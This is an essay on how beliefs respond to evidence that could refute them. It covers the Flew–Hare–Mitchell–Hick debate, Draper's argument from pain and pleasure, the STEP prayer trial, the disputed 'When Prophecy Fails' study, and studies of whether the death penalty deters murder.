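The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare conceded that Flew's argument succeeded on its own terms, but denied that religious belief is an assertion. His reply appears with Basil Mitchell's in *Theology & Falsification*, a symposium reprinted in 1971. Hare imagines a lunatic who is convinced that all dons, or university teachers, want to murder him. His friends introduce him to the kindest dons they can find, and he takes the kindness as proof of cunning. By Flew's test the lunatic asserts nothing, but his view of dons still differs from everyone else's in a way that matters.

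Hare invented the word "blik" for a basic attitude of this kind. Sane people have bliks too. Hare trusted the steel in his car's steering, although no number of safe journeys could prove it would hold on the next one. He thought David Hume had shown that all our dealings with the world depend on bliks in the same way. He also thought we need a blik before we can decide what counts as an explanation.

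Hare's example of the lunatic does not really support him, because the lunatic is wrong about a matter of fact. If all dons wanted to murder him, it would be very strange for so many of them to have had the chance and not taken it. He refuses to accept this evidence, but his claim still has content. Trust in a car's steering is a better example, because it depends on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which nobody can test without relying on it. But belief in a loving God seems much more specific than that assumption.

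Flew objected that Hare's religion was hardly Christianity, since Christians mean to say something about the universe and who made it. He also thought bliks could not serve believers' purposes. If "you ought to do it because it is God's will" means only "you ought to do it", the speaker has given no reason. Flew compared people who take comfort from such statements to a man who tries to clear his overdraft with a cheque drawn on the same account. Some later philosophers were nevertheless willing to give up claims about the universe and its maker. D. Z. Phillips accepted "religion without propositions" as a description of his view, and Flew credited Hare with the first stimulus for it.

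Mitchell agreed with Flew that religious statements are assertions, but said Flew had misdescribed how believers treat contrary evidence. In Mitchell's parable, a partisan in an occupied country spends a night talking with a stranger, who says he commands the resistance and asks the partisan to trust him whatever happens. The partisan is completely convinced. Afterwards he sometimes sees the Stranger helping the resistance, and sometimes sees him in police uniform, handing patriots over to the enemy. The partisan still says of the Stranger, "He is on our side". He admits that the betrayals count against this belief, but will not let them count decisively, because he has promised to trust the Stranger.

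The partisan's friends ask what the Stranger would have to do to change his mind, and he refuses to answer. Mitchell did not think anyone could say in advance how long such trust remains reasonable. It depends on how strong the first impression was and whether the partisan feels the force of the evidence against the Stranger. If he dismissed every betrayal as unimportant, people would rightly think him thoughtless or insane.

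Mitchell's partisan can reasonably keep trusting the Stranger through several apparent betrayals if the initial reasons for trust are good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first night justifies odds of 100 to 1 that the Stranger is loyal, and that each apparent betrayal is three times as probable if he is a traitor. After one betrayal the odds are still 33 to 1. After four they are close to even, and after five they favour treachery. Acts of help would push them back up. But a promise never to give up trust is not evidence about the Stranger.

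Flew pointed out in the same debate that God also has fewer excuses than the Stranger. A resistance leader may have to wear a police uniform as a disguise, or may be unable to help, but an all-powerful and all-knowing God cannot lack the means or the information. The comparison also assumes that believers have had something like the partisan's night of conversation, which sceptics dispute.

In *Theology and Verification*, John Hick (1960) tried to answer Flew's challenge by appealing to experience after death. He imagined two men travelling the same road. One believes that it leads to a Celestial City and takes its pleasures as encouragement and its hardships as training. The other thinks that it leads nowhere. They may expect the same things around the next corner, but their disagreement is real from the start, because when they turn the last corner it will be clear which of them was right.

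Hick argued that some claims can be proved if true but not disproved if false. His mathematical example was that three successive sevens occur somewhere in the decimal expansion of pi. Someone could prove this by finding them, but no search could disprove it, because the expansion never ends. (Computers have since found them.) Likewise, people who survive death will know that they have, but if death is the end, the dead cannot find that out.

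Survival alone would not prove that God exists, since an atheist could wake up after death in a universe without a God. Hick therefore also required an experience of God's purpose being fulfilled. The philosopher Kai Nielsen rejected Hick's attempt to show that statements about God are factual, a criticism George Mavrodes discusses in *God and Verification*. One difficulty is that a person must already understand what "God's purpose" means to recognise its fulfilment.

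Even if Hick was right, he had shown only that theism has factual content. He said that what people experience after death is no evidence for anyone still alive. In a later article, *Eschatological Verification Reconsidered*, he called the world "religiously ambiguous", meaning that people can experience it religiously or non-religiously.

### The flowers and the weeds

Flew's explorers start arguing over a mixture of flowers and weeds, but once they build a fence they never go back to that evidence. The American philosopher Paul Draper in effect returned to it in *Pain and Pleasure* (1989). He asked whether the pain and pleasure in the world are more probable if God exists or if nobody is looking after us, rather than asking what would refute belief in God.

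Draper defined theism as the claim that an all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect person created the universe. He compared it with what he called the Hypothesis of Indifference, an idea that goes back to Hume. *Humean Arguments from Evil against Theism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises this hypothesis as the view that no creator cares about the world one way or the other. On this view, the lives of humans and animals do not result from the kindness or malice of any nonhuman person.

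Draper let O stand for everything we know, from observation and from other people's reports, about who feels pain and pleasure and when. He divided it into three parts:

- O₁: moral agents, such as adult humans, feel pain and pleasure that help them survive and reproduce.
- O₂: other creatures, such as animals and babies, do too.
- O₃: many creatures also feel pain and pleasure that have no known biological use.

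For either hypothesis h, the probability of the whole is then:

P(O given h) = P(O₁ given h) × P(O₂ given h and O₁) × P(O₃ given h, O₁ and O₂)

Draper argued that indifference makes the overall pattern of pain and pleasure much more probable than theism does. Hearts, eyes and lungs help animals survive and reproduce. If nobody designed pain and pleasure for a moral purpose, we should expect them to do the same, and mostly they do. Touching a fire hurts, and eating when hungry is pleasant. We should also expect pain to continue when it no longer helps, as it does in someone dying of burns.

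If theism is true, we have less reason to expect this pattern. Pain is bad in itself and pleasure is good in itself, so a good God would need moral reasons for allowing pain and for distributing pleasure. Such a God could also have made animals that avoid fire without agony. It would be surprising if God's moral reasons matched the needs of survival so closely. And where pain has no biological use, we might expect it to have a visible moral one, such as improving the sufferer's character, but often it seems to have none.

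If each of the three parts were twice as probable on indifference as on theism, the likelihood ratio would be 8 to 1. These numbers are invented, since Draper gave no exact ones. He took indifference to be at least as probable as theism before anyone considers pain and pleasure, and held that theism is then probably false unless other evidence favours it. A believer may think there is such evidence, as Mitchell's partisan did.

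Theists often reply that God allows suffering for the sake of free will or moral growth. Draper asks how probable it is, on theism alone, that God has such a reason. Suppose O has a probability of 50 per cent on indifference, but only 5 per cent on theism if God has no such reason. The ratio is 10 to 1. Now suppose that O's probability on theism rises to 50 per cent if God has the reason, but that theism makes it only 20 per cent likely that he does. The overall probability of O on theism is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.14, and the ratio falls to about 3.6 to 1. The explanation helps theism, but much less than it would if God were likely, on theism, to have that reason.

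Other philosophers reply that we should not expect to understand God's reasons at all. This view is called skeptical theism, although Timothy Perrine notes in the encyclopedia entry *Skeptical Theism* that an atheist can consistently accept it. Stephen Wykstra revived the idea in 1984 against William Rowe, who had described a fawn burning to death in a forest fire. Rowe could think of no greater good that required God to permit this, and inferred that there probably was none.

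Wykstra answered that failing to see something is evidence of its absence only if we would probably see it if it were there. A doctor who drops a needle on the floor cannot tell by looking that it is free of bacteria, because it would look the same with bacteria on it. Wykstra thought that we are to God as a baby is to its parents, and a baby cannot judge their plans for its life. Others compare us to a chess novice who knows that a grandmaster wants to win but cannot see how each move helps.

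Rowe replied to the comparison with parents that if God had to let us suffer for reasons we could not grasp, we should expect God at least to tell us so or to comfort us. Many people suffer without any sign of either. Michael Bergmann and other skeptical theists answer that there may be an unknown reason for the silence too. They say we have no good reason to think the goods we know of are typical of all the goods there are.

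Draper's argument does not depend on failing to see God's reasons, so Wykstra's point about the needle does not answer it directly. Skeptical theists can still object that nobody can judge how probable this pattern of pain would be if God existed. Draper answers that God might have reasons we cannot see for permitting suffering, but might equally have such reasons for preventing it. Unless we know that unseen reasons for permitting it are more likely, unseen reasons do not change the comparison.

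The skeptical reply also undermines some arguments for God. If we cannot say what God would probably do, we cannot say that God would probably create an orderly universe, answer prayers or appear to mystics, so these cannot support theism either. Believers who rely on faith may not mind this, but those who argue from the order of nature cannot easily accept it. The reply did not originate as an ad hoc defense, though, since the idea that God's purposes exceed human understanding is as old as the Book of Job.

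Flew eventually came to believe in God, which he described in a reply to the biologist Richard Dawkins as a conversion to deism, the belief in a creator who does not intervene in the world. Such a God is compatible with the Hypothesis of Indifference, so Draper's evidence counts against a loving God but does not decide between deism and atheism.

### Praying for strangers

Prayer seems to offer a more direct test, because many people believe it helps the sick. By 2001, two trials with heart patients had reported a benefit and one had found none. A much larger trial, the Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP), recruited patients at six American hospitals between 1998 and 2000. According to Relias Media's *Study says*, it cost $2.4 million, and the Templeton Foundation paid for it.

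In *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)*, Benson, Dusek and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 1,802 patients to three groups before heart-bypass surgery. Two Catholic groups and one Protestant group received each patient's first name and the initial of the surname. They prayed for 14 days, starting the night before the operation, "for a successful surgery with a quick, healthy recovery and no complications". The researchers stated beforehand what complication rates would count as a worthwhile benefit. Neither they nor the auditors who checked the medical records knew each patient's group.

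| What patients were told | Study prayers | Patients | Rate if prayer helped | Any complication within 30 days | Major event | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They might or might not receive prayer | Yes | 604 | 40% | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| They might or might not receive prayer | No | 597 | 50% | 51% | 13% | 14 |
| They would receive prayer | Yes | 601 | 30% | 59% | 14% | 13 |

The prayers made no detectable difference to the complication rate among patients who did not know whether anyone was praying for them. If chance errors follow the normal curve, this result is about 1,800 times as probable if the prayers did nothing as if they lowered the rate by ten percentage points. The ratio falls to about 9 to 1 for a benefit of five points, and to less than 2 to 1 for a benefit of two. So the trial practically excluded the large effect the researchers had looked for, but not a small one.

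Among patients who knew that strangers were praying for them, 59 per cent had complications, compared with 52 per cent of those who were unsure. Benson and colleagues had no clear explanation for the difference, which only just reached their threshold for statistical significance, and thought it might be due to chance. Major events were more common among patients who received prayers without knowing it than among those who received none, and this difference was almost as unlikely to arise by chance. They gave it less weight because it was not one of their two main comparisons.

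In the detailed results for the two groups who were unsure whether they were being prayed for, 26 per cent of those who received prayers had heart complications, compared with 31 per cent of those who did not. But 10 per cent of those who received prayers had complications from the operation itself, compared with 7 per cent of those who did not. Taken alone, each difference would arise by chance about one time in twenty. A believer could quote the first difference and a critic the second, so it mattered that the researchers had chosen their main measure in advance.

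The plain medical reading was that the prayers did not work. Allen Shaughnessy, summarising the trial for family doctors, concluded that prayer by a Christian group does not make complications after heart surgery less likely. He added that the trial had not studied patients' own prayers or those of friends and family. This limit matters because about 96 per cent of the patients expected people they knew to pray for them. The trial therefore compared patients who probably received a lot of prayer with patients who received that and a little more from strangers.

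Believers read the result in several ways. Bob Barth, the spiritual director of Silent Unity, the Protestant group that had taken part, told The New York Times that his members had seen prayer work and knew that it did. This is the kind of confirmation Popper distrusted, since most patients recover from bypass surgery whether or not anyone prays. A hospital chaplain, J. Vincent Guss, objected to the trial itself because it treated prayer as a medical technique that should work if used properly. Two of the investigators, the researcher Jeffery Dusek and the chaplain Dean Marek, told the Harvard Gazette (2006) that enough anecdotal evidence existed to justify a scientific look.

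Dawkins ridiculed the trial in *The God Delusion* (2006), but his more serious complaint was about religious writers who explained its failure afterwards. He cited the theologian Richard Swinburne, who had argued that God answers prayers only when people offer them for good reasons. Dawkins had a point, because someone who would have welcomed a positive result cannot dismiss a negative one by saying that God does not take part in experiments.

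But some Christians had objected before they knew the result. In 2000, when two trials had reported that prayer worked, an Anglican working group said that using prayer as therapy challenged religious belief. A critique the following year cited Massah, where the Israelites put God to the test in Exodus. Mitchell's partisan refuses to test the Stranger for a similar reason. Because these critics had given up any support from successful trials, they could ignore a failed one without inconsistency.

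Dusek and colleagues had also written in advance, in a 2002 description of the design, that STEP could not determine whether God exists or responds to prayer. The result counts strongly against the claim that prayers by strangers under these conditions greatly reduce complications. It counts against God's existence only to the extent that a God would have been likely to answer those prayers, and most theologians would consider that unlikely.

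### When facts threaten a belief

Flew thought that believers often make a claim harder to test when the evidence goes against it. Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015), in *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability*, looked for this tendency in four experiments on religious and political beliefs. They proposed that untestable beliefs benefit the people who hold them in two ways.

One advantage of untestable beliefs is that people can hold them more confidently. When their beliefs seemed impossible to test, religious participants in the first two experiments held them with more conviction, and political partisans criticised their opponents more severely. The other advantage is protection from facts that threaten a belief. In the third experiment, religious participants who had read such facts gave more weight to untestable reasons for believing.

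The fourth experiment was about same-sex marriage and parenting. Both supporters and opponents who read facts that threatened their view said the issue was less a matter of fact and more one of moral opinion, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Pacific Standard. So the habit is not limited to religious people or to one side in politics.

It is harder to say whether these participants were unreasonable. Many people support or oppose same-sex marriage for moral reasons that do not depend on how children fare. If someone shows them an awkward finding about parenting, they can properly answer that children's welfare was never their main reason. The answer looks suspicious here because it changed with the facts participants read. But that difference could have arisen because people who read unwelcome facts played down the importance of facts, or because people who read welcome ones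 exaggerated it.

Friesen and his colleagues also saw some value in untestable beliefs. The British Psychological Society's summary of the paper mentions "genocide is wrong" as a conviction that people may be better off not having to defend with evidence. It also reports their speculation that many beliefs lose their factual support over time and become harder to challenge. The experiments did not follow anyone long enough to test that.

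No other team seems to have published a direct replication, so the findings deserve some caution. In a stronger version of the experiment, people would write down which facts would change their minds before seeing any, much as Flew asked believers to do in 1950. Researchers could then see who kept to their answer.

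## The flood that did not come in 1954

Flew asked believers what would have to happen before they gave up their belief. For the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, an obvious answer was the failure of her predictions. Martin believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before.

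Three psychologists and several paid observers posed as believers and joined the group to see what would happen when the flood did not come. They reported that the members kept their faith and began seeking converts, and their account became a standard example of how people cling to refuted beliefs. Thomas Kelly, an independent researcher who had read their private notes, argued in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025) that the account is largely false.

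### A night in Oak Park

Martin's most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian, both former missionaries. Laughead sent warnings of the flood to editors and promoted Martin's teachings so persistently that he lost his job shortly before the predicted date. Newspapers then reported the story and mocked it.

On 20 December the believers gathered at Martin's house. They had practised a password, prepared stamped envelopes as passports and removed all metal from their clothes. Several times Martin told them to go outside to meet a saucer, but none came. Some gave up and left. Early the next morning she announced a new message: the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The members had refused most interviews until then, but now they contacted the newspapers themselves. They also announced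 that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve in the hope of a late rescue.

The Christmas message was an ad hoc change by Popper's rule, because nobody could check whether God had cancelled a flood. The carol singing did provide a new test, but when that failed too, Martin said spacemen had been hiding among the onlookers.

### The result the psychologists wanted

Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter told the story in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). They expected the prophecy's failure to cause cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy cannot easily decide it was nonsense. He may instead explain the failure away and then try to persuade other people, because a belief is easier to hold when others share it.

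They named five conditions for this. Members must believe the prediction deeply and have done things for it that are hard to undo. The prediction must be specific enough to fail, and its failure must be undeniable. Members must also have the support of other believers.

This was a risky prediction in Popper's sense, because most people would expect a failed prophet to lose followers and fall silent. It also required the group to have recruited little before the date and much more afterwards. *When Prophecy Fails* reports that the group made one brief effort in August and September, with two press releases and a few talks, and then largely avoided publicity. The book suggests that dissonance might also explain why the early Christians became missionaries after the crucifixion.

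### Recruiting before the date

Many of Kelly's documents come from a box of Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan. According to Luke Lyman in The Spectator, Festinger's family had ordered the library to keep it sealed for 70 years. Others were already public in 1956. The book says that apparently none of the more than fifty people who received Laughead's first letter published it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine Roundhouse. The letter announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. The October issue carried a second letter. In the papers of Gray Barker, who edited a UFO magazine, Kelly found messages that Martin had written down that spring. One told her to "spread the news, tell the story, and be fearless in the doing".

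The observers' notes describe more recruiting. Martin complained that the police were watching her because of her work with high-school students, and said her job until the cataclysm was to gather recruits. Festinger and Schachter saw Laughead tell five teenage boys that only 144,000 people would be saved, and called it "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids". On 18 December Riecken wrote that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

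The notes from the last days before the predicted flood are weaker evidence than Kelly suggests. By 18 December the group had already waited for one rescue that did not come, so a defender of *When Prophecy Fails* can treat that weekend's recruiting as a reaction to the first disappointment, as the book itself does. The messages from April and May are much harder to explain this way. If any disappointment can explain recruiting, a group that is always expecting saucers will nearly always have had a recent one, so the theory rules out very little.

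The book treats two visitors with the same looseness. In early December a cemetery plot salesman came to the house, and Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prediction to him. The authors included this in their account of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the authors presented this as an example of the group's technique for winning converts.

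That leaves their main evidence, the members' calls to the newspapers on 21 December. Kelly thinks the members had been too busy preparing to leave the planet to talk to hostile reporters, and afterwards wanted to give their own side. People in that position would probably have called the press whether or not they were relieving dissonance, so the calls do little to decide between the explanations. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, had already pointed out that the group also sought press attention before that date.

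### Brother Henry

Festinger and his co-authors wrote that they had tried to influence the group as little as possible. But the members called Riecken "Brother Henry" and looked to him for messages, and he noted in early December that he could have taken over the movement if he'd had a message to give them. Another observer, Liz Williams, told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a luminous man who saved her from a flood. She later faked messages from space for a member in Michigan. Martin took the arrival of Williams and a fellow observer as independent confirmation of her beliefs. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers made up about a third of the group.

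Riecken's and Festinger's notes also describe the night itself. Martin first offered a different explanation for the missing saucers. Riecken called it "pretty dense" and walked out, and Laughead followed him. Riecken told Laughead he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and cut every bridge, and added, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken took this as confirmation of Festinger's theory. He then went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Festinger wrote that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing the Christmas message.

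Kelly concludes that Riecken drove all of this. The order of events supports that conclusion but does not prove it, because Martin had produced one explanation before Riecken walked out and might have found a better one without him. Kelly also stretches a quotation. His abstract says Riecken admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events of the study, but in the note Riecken claims only to have precipitated "quite a scene inside of the house". Even so, the group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, and he rejected one explanation and then announced that his faith was restored, so nobody can now tell what the members would have done by themselves.

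The most serious discrepancy concerns a sealed box of Martin's prophecies. In the book, a believer called Mark keeps the box and will not break the seal even to get his own papers back, which the authors offer as an example of faith surviving failure. But according to their notes from January 1955, Riecken, posing as the spacemen's "earthly verifier", obtained the box, put a magical seal on it and gave it to Don Salzman, one of the paid observers. Unless the box changed hands in some way they did not record, the authors seem to have invented the incident.

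### How long belief lasted

Kelly accepts that members went on believing for several days, and at least one was still asking Martin for messages in January. But Festinger and his co-authors claimed much more, writing that Martin and the Laugheads came through with their faith "firm, unshaken and lasting".

Kelly's best evidence against this is an article that Barker published in 1955, in which Martin said she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She later taught under the name Sister Thedra, and her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings. According to Kelly, she does not defend the flood prediction or the Christmas message in any of them.

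The three authors blamed the group's collapse on outside trouble. Martin had fled Chicago because people were threatening to commit her to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting in court to keep their children. This could explain why the members scattered, but not why Martin never revived the message later, when she had new followers who believed in her powers.

Kelly's claim that Martin recanted seems too strong. In the words he quotes, she denied ever expecting a physical rescue, but did not admit that she had been wrong. Laughead told Barker that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Both were changing what the prophecy had meant. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted, and in May 1955 they waited for another saucer, this time on the word of a different medium.

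Aaron Gulyas, a historian who studies UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focused rather narrowly on recruiting and should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO belief deepened after the failure. Kelly's paper contains an answer to this. When Festinger and his co-authors discussed Christians who had expected Christ to return in 1844, they said these people should have given up their own sect's teaching, but did not say they should have given up Christianity. By the same standard, Martin's followers needed to give up only the flood prediction.

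Gulyas and Kelly are describing different beliefs. Martin predicted a flood on a specific day, so events could refute her prediction, and within months she and Laughead had stopped defending it in its original form. The belief that spacemen send messages survived, but it had not ruled out any event on a particular day.

### Other groups that named a date

Melton thought that a failed prediction rarely destroys a religious group. Outsiders notice only the prediction, he argued, but members also have friendships and a large body of other beliefs. They usually decide that the event did happen, in a spiritual form that nobody could see.

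Melton's best example is the Millerites, the Christians who expected Christ's return in 1844. William Miller had worked out the date from the Bible, and when the last of his dates passed on 22 October he confessed his error, but most of his estimated 50,000 followers would not. One of them, Hiram Edson, concluded that the date marked Christ's entry into the inner room of a temple in heaven, not his return to earth. Those who agreed became the Seventh-day Adventists. They kept Miller's date by attaching it to an event that no one on earth could check. Festinger and his co-authors had written that the movement virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845, but Melton pointed out that it still had several million members.

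*The Truth of Messages from Beyond* (2026) goes further than Melton, arguing that events can refute only a specific expectation that people draw from a prophecy, never the prophecy itself. This applies Duhem's point about physics to oracles, with the interpretation as the auxiliary assumption. The argument works well for a riddle or an obscure verse of scripture, but less well for Martin, who had named the disaster and the day.

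Studies of other groups have given little support to the prediction about recruiting. In 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published a study of about 135 members of a Pentecostal church who had spent 42 days in underground shelters, waiting for a nuclear war. The members did not try harder to win converts afterwards. Kelly cites this as a case where conviction did not endure either. But Melton, using the same study, reports that the members said their faith had grown stronger. They reread their leader's prophecies and decided she had never predicted an imminent attack.

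The longest study followed a small Baha'i sect in Montana. Its leader, Leland Jensen, predicted that a nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980, and his followers built fallout shelters. In *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) judged that the group met all five of Festinger's conditions. At the first meeting after the date, Jensen urged members to teach "as you never have before" and brought a large box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took one. Recruiting stopped and attendance fell sharply, although six months passed before anyone left the sect.

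Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, had made twenty predictions by 1995. They behaved much as Festinger would have expected, sending out press releases after each failure to insist that they had been right. Chase had predicted that a nuclear bomb would destroy New York in November 1992. When terrorists attacked the World Trade Center with an ordinary bomb three months later, he found a verse in the Book of Daniel that allowed for an extra "season", and he later claimed "a 100 percent track record".

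Ordinary members dealt with the later predictions by expecting less from them. They made few preparations and said beforehand that a date might be a mistake or a test of faith. By 1996 Balch and colleagues found only one who still placed much emphasis on the predictions. Festinger's theory did not distinguish between leaders and followers, but a leader usually has more to lose by admitting that a date was wrong.

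### Counting the survivors

In 1999 the sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed the research and agreed with Melton that many groups survive a failed prophecy, though he thought Festinger had overemphasized recruiting. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, objects that surviving groups are easier to find. A group that breaks up after a few weeks may leave nothing to study.

This bias can be large. Suppose 100 groups name a date and 30 of them survive its failure. If scholars later hear about 60 per cent of the survivors but only 10 per cent of the others, they will know of 18 groups that survived and 7 that did not. They will conclude that 72 per cent survive, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

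Kelly also disputes the published cases. Melton and Dawson both counted Martin's group as a survivor. Kelly says that of Melton's five examples, two fell apart immediately, one lost many members and one left too little evidence to tell. He also says that Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor although, according to Dawson's own source, it no longer existed. Kelly concludes that the most common outcome is that the group ends.

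His tally also has a weakness, since it relies on whichever cases other scholars happened to publish. But if those cases include too many survivors, as he argues, the true survival rate is lower than his tally implies. Studies that start before the predicted date avoid this problem because the researchers choose a group without knowing its fate, but the two cases here are far too few to give a rate. The group Festinger studied dissolved, while the one Jensen led lasted, though its branches in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded after 1980.

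Kelly finds that groups do better when they base a prophecy on an authority that many people already accept, such as the Bible, than when they rely on a leader's own revelations. This seems plausible, because Edson could say that Miller had misread the Bible and still trust it, while Martin's followers had only her word for what the spacemen had told her.

### What the theory's defenders say

Kelly's paper and an article in The New Yorker led some people to doubt cognitive dissonance altogether. The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones replied to the magazine in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They wrote that the original theory never implied that belief always grows stronger after a failed prediction, or that the effect lasts forever. They added that Festinger had set out five precise conditions for the effect.

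This reply is only partly convincing. The 1956 book did claim that its main characters' faith lasted. The five conditions made the theory testable, and Jensen's followers met them in 1980 and stopped recruiting. It is hard to think of a result that would count against the theory's claim about recruiting if this one does not.

Their other argument is stronger. Thousands of later experiments that did not involve Martin have tested dissonance, so the theory does not depend on her. In a 1975 experiment, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God came to believe in his divinity more strongly. Gulyas also thinks the theory can survive the flaws in the original study.

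The experiments have problems too. In 2024 a large group of laboratories asked students to write in favour of higher tuition fees at their own university. The students' opinions moved towards what they had written, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that students given a choice about writing will change their opinions more than the others, but they did not. The Harmon-Joneses reply that even the students with little choice felt fairly free. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), who ran the study, answered the critics in *When Replication Fails* and pointed to widespread weaknesses in dissonance research, including samples that were too small.

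The Harmon-Joneses end with a weaker argument. Two experts had sent the New Yorker's reporter criticisms that she left out, and the Harmon-Joneses say her omission supports dissonance theory, because the theory predicts that people avoid unwelcome information. Popper had heard Freudians explain their critics' objections in much the same way. A reporter might also leave out criticisms because she had too little space or found them unpersuasive, so the omission is poor evidence for the theory.

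Others have looked for motives behind the dispute. Christian Scholar's Review's *When the Book about When Prophecy Fails Fails* welcomed Kelly's findings and rejected any comparison between Martin's followers and the early Christians. The hosts of the podcast Decoding the Gurus, in *Decoding Academia 35* (2026), discussed whether Kelly might be interpreting the case from a Christian perspective. Kelly quotes Festinger's recollection of growing up in a "thoroughly atheistic home". None of this affects whether Roundhouse printed Laughead's letter. Kelly has put scans of the archive papers online, so anyone who distrusts him can check them.

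Kelly believes that Festinger and his co-authors deliberately misled their readers, and the story of the box is hard to explain otherwise. But much of the rest is what one might expect from people who were certain of their theory and interpreted each visitor and telephone call in light of it. Festinger also later described the group as more committed. In 1956 he and his co-authors wrote that only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan were heavily committed. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, he described a group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely" in the messages.

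Martin's prediction and Festinger's both failed, but Festinger's was much easier to present as a success. Anyone could see on 21 December that there was no flood. Festinger and his co-authors had predicted that the believers would recruit more and keep believing, but they seem not to have decided beforehand what would count as recruiting or how long the belief had to last.

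## Does the death penalty deter murder?

Festinger and his co-authors believed that contrary evidence can make a conviction stronger. In 1979 three psychologists reported the same effect in a laboratory experiment in which Stanford students read two invented studies of the death penalty with opposite results. Real studies also conflict. Economists have variously estimated that each execution in the United States prevents 8, 18 or 150 murders, while others have concluded from much the same data that executions may cause murders.

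### Eight lives per execution

The usual argument for deterrence is that people do less of something when the punishment for it is harsher. But executions might also spread the idea that killing is an acceptable form of revenge, an effect criminologists call brutalization. And a murderer who already faces execution has little more to lose by killing a witness. Researchers can't tell from theory alone which of these effects is largest, so they have to look at the data.

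*Uses and Abuses of Empirical Evidence in the Death Penalty Debate* (Donohue and Wolfers, 2006) describes how those figures entered American law. The sociologist Thorsten Sellin compared neighbouring states from 1920 to 1963, and his work made many people doubt that the death penalty deterred anyone. Executions almost stopped in the late 1960s, and in 1972 the Supreme Court struck down the death-penalty laws then in force. In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich analysed national figures and concluded that each execution had prevented seven or eight murders. A year later Robert Bork, representing the federal government, cited this estimate before the Court, which allowed executions to resume. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that no convincing evidence either supported or refuted deterrence, but added that for many murderers the death penalty "undoubtedly is a significant deterrent".

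Ehrlich's estimate depended heavily on the years from 1963 to 1969, when executions dwindled to zero and murders rose steeply. When Peter Passell and John Taylor applied his model only to the years from 1935 to 1962, they found no deterrent effect. A National Academy of Sciences report concluded in 1978 that his result came almost entirely from the opposite trends of the 1960s, and that his elaborate model added little.

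Later estimates were sometimes much larger. In 2004 Hashem Dezhbakhsh and Joanna Shepherd analysed the years from 1960 to 2000, and their result implies about 150 fewer murders per execution. That rate is hard to believe, because it would mean that the 65 executions of 2003 prevented nearly 10,000 murders in a country that had 16,503 that year.

Donohue and Wolfers suspected that something other than executions was driving the murder rate, so they looked at Canada. Its murder rate was about a third of the American rate but rose and fell at nearly the same times. Murders rose in both countries after the US Supreme Court's 1972 decision, which did not apply in Canada.

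A defender of deterrence could reply that Canada had held its last execution in 1962, so by the early 1970s neither country was executing anyone, and murder might have risen in both for that reason. The years after 1976 are harder for the defender to explain. The United States brought the death penalty back and Canada abolished it, yet over the next two decades the murder rate stayed high in the United States and fell in Canada.

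### Why the figures are so weak

Another well-known study found that each execution prevents 18 murders. Donohue and Wolfers repeated the analysis with standard adjustments for the structure of the data. Such adjustments usually account for the similarity of murder rates in one place from year to year, which means that a thousand figures contain less information than a thousand independent ones. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan (2006) reports in *Death penalty deterrence* that the result was a range from 119 lives saved per execution to 82 lives lost.

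The adjustment left the estimate at about 18 lives saved, the middle of that range, but showed that it could easily be wrong by a hundred in either direction. If this is a 95 per cent range and the errors are normally distributed, the data favour "18 lives saved" over "no effect" by only about 1.07 to 1, and over "18 lives lost" by about 1.3 to 1. Nyhan wrote that the reanalysis "demolishes" the claim of deterrence. It does demolish the claim to have measured a deterrent effect, but a ratio so close to 1 is not evidence against deterrence.

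Other changes in method changed the estimate itself. Executions may affect murders, but murders also affect how often states execute people, and economists try to separate the two effects by using an outside factor that affects only executions. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Researchers Find Flaws in Studies Claiming Deterrent Effect*, Donohue and Wolfers made very small changes to this part of the method and got estimates from 429 lives saved per execution to 86 lost. They called these numbers "outside the bounds of credibility". They also wrote that, on balance, the death penalty may increase murder. This is a little inconsistent with their longer paper, where they said they were unsure even whether the effect was positive or negative.

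Deterrence is hard to detect mainly because American states execute very few people. Of the 3,374 prisoners on death row at the start of 2003, fewer than 2 per cent were executed that year, and there were about 250 murders for every execution. If Ehrlich was right that each execution prevents eight murders, the executions of 2003 prevented 520, equal to about 3 per cent of that year's total. The national total fell by more than 5 per cent in several years of the 1990s, for reasons criminologists still dispute. Changes like these could easily hide an effect of the size Ehrlich claimed.

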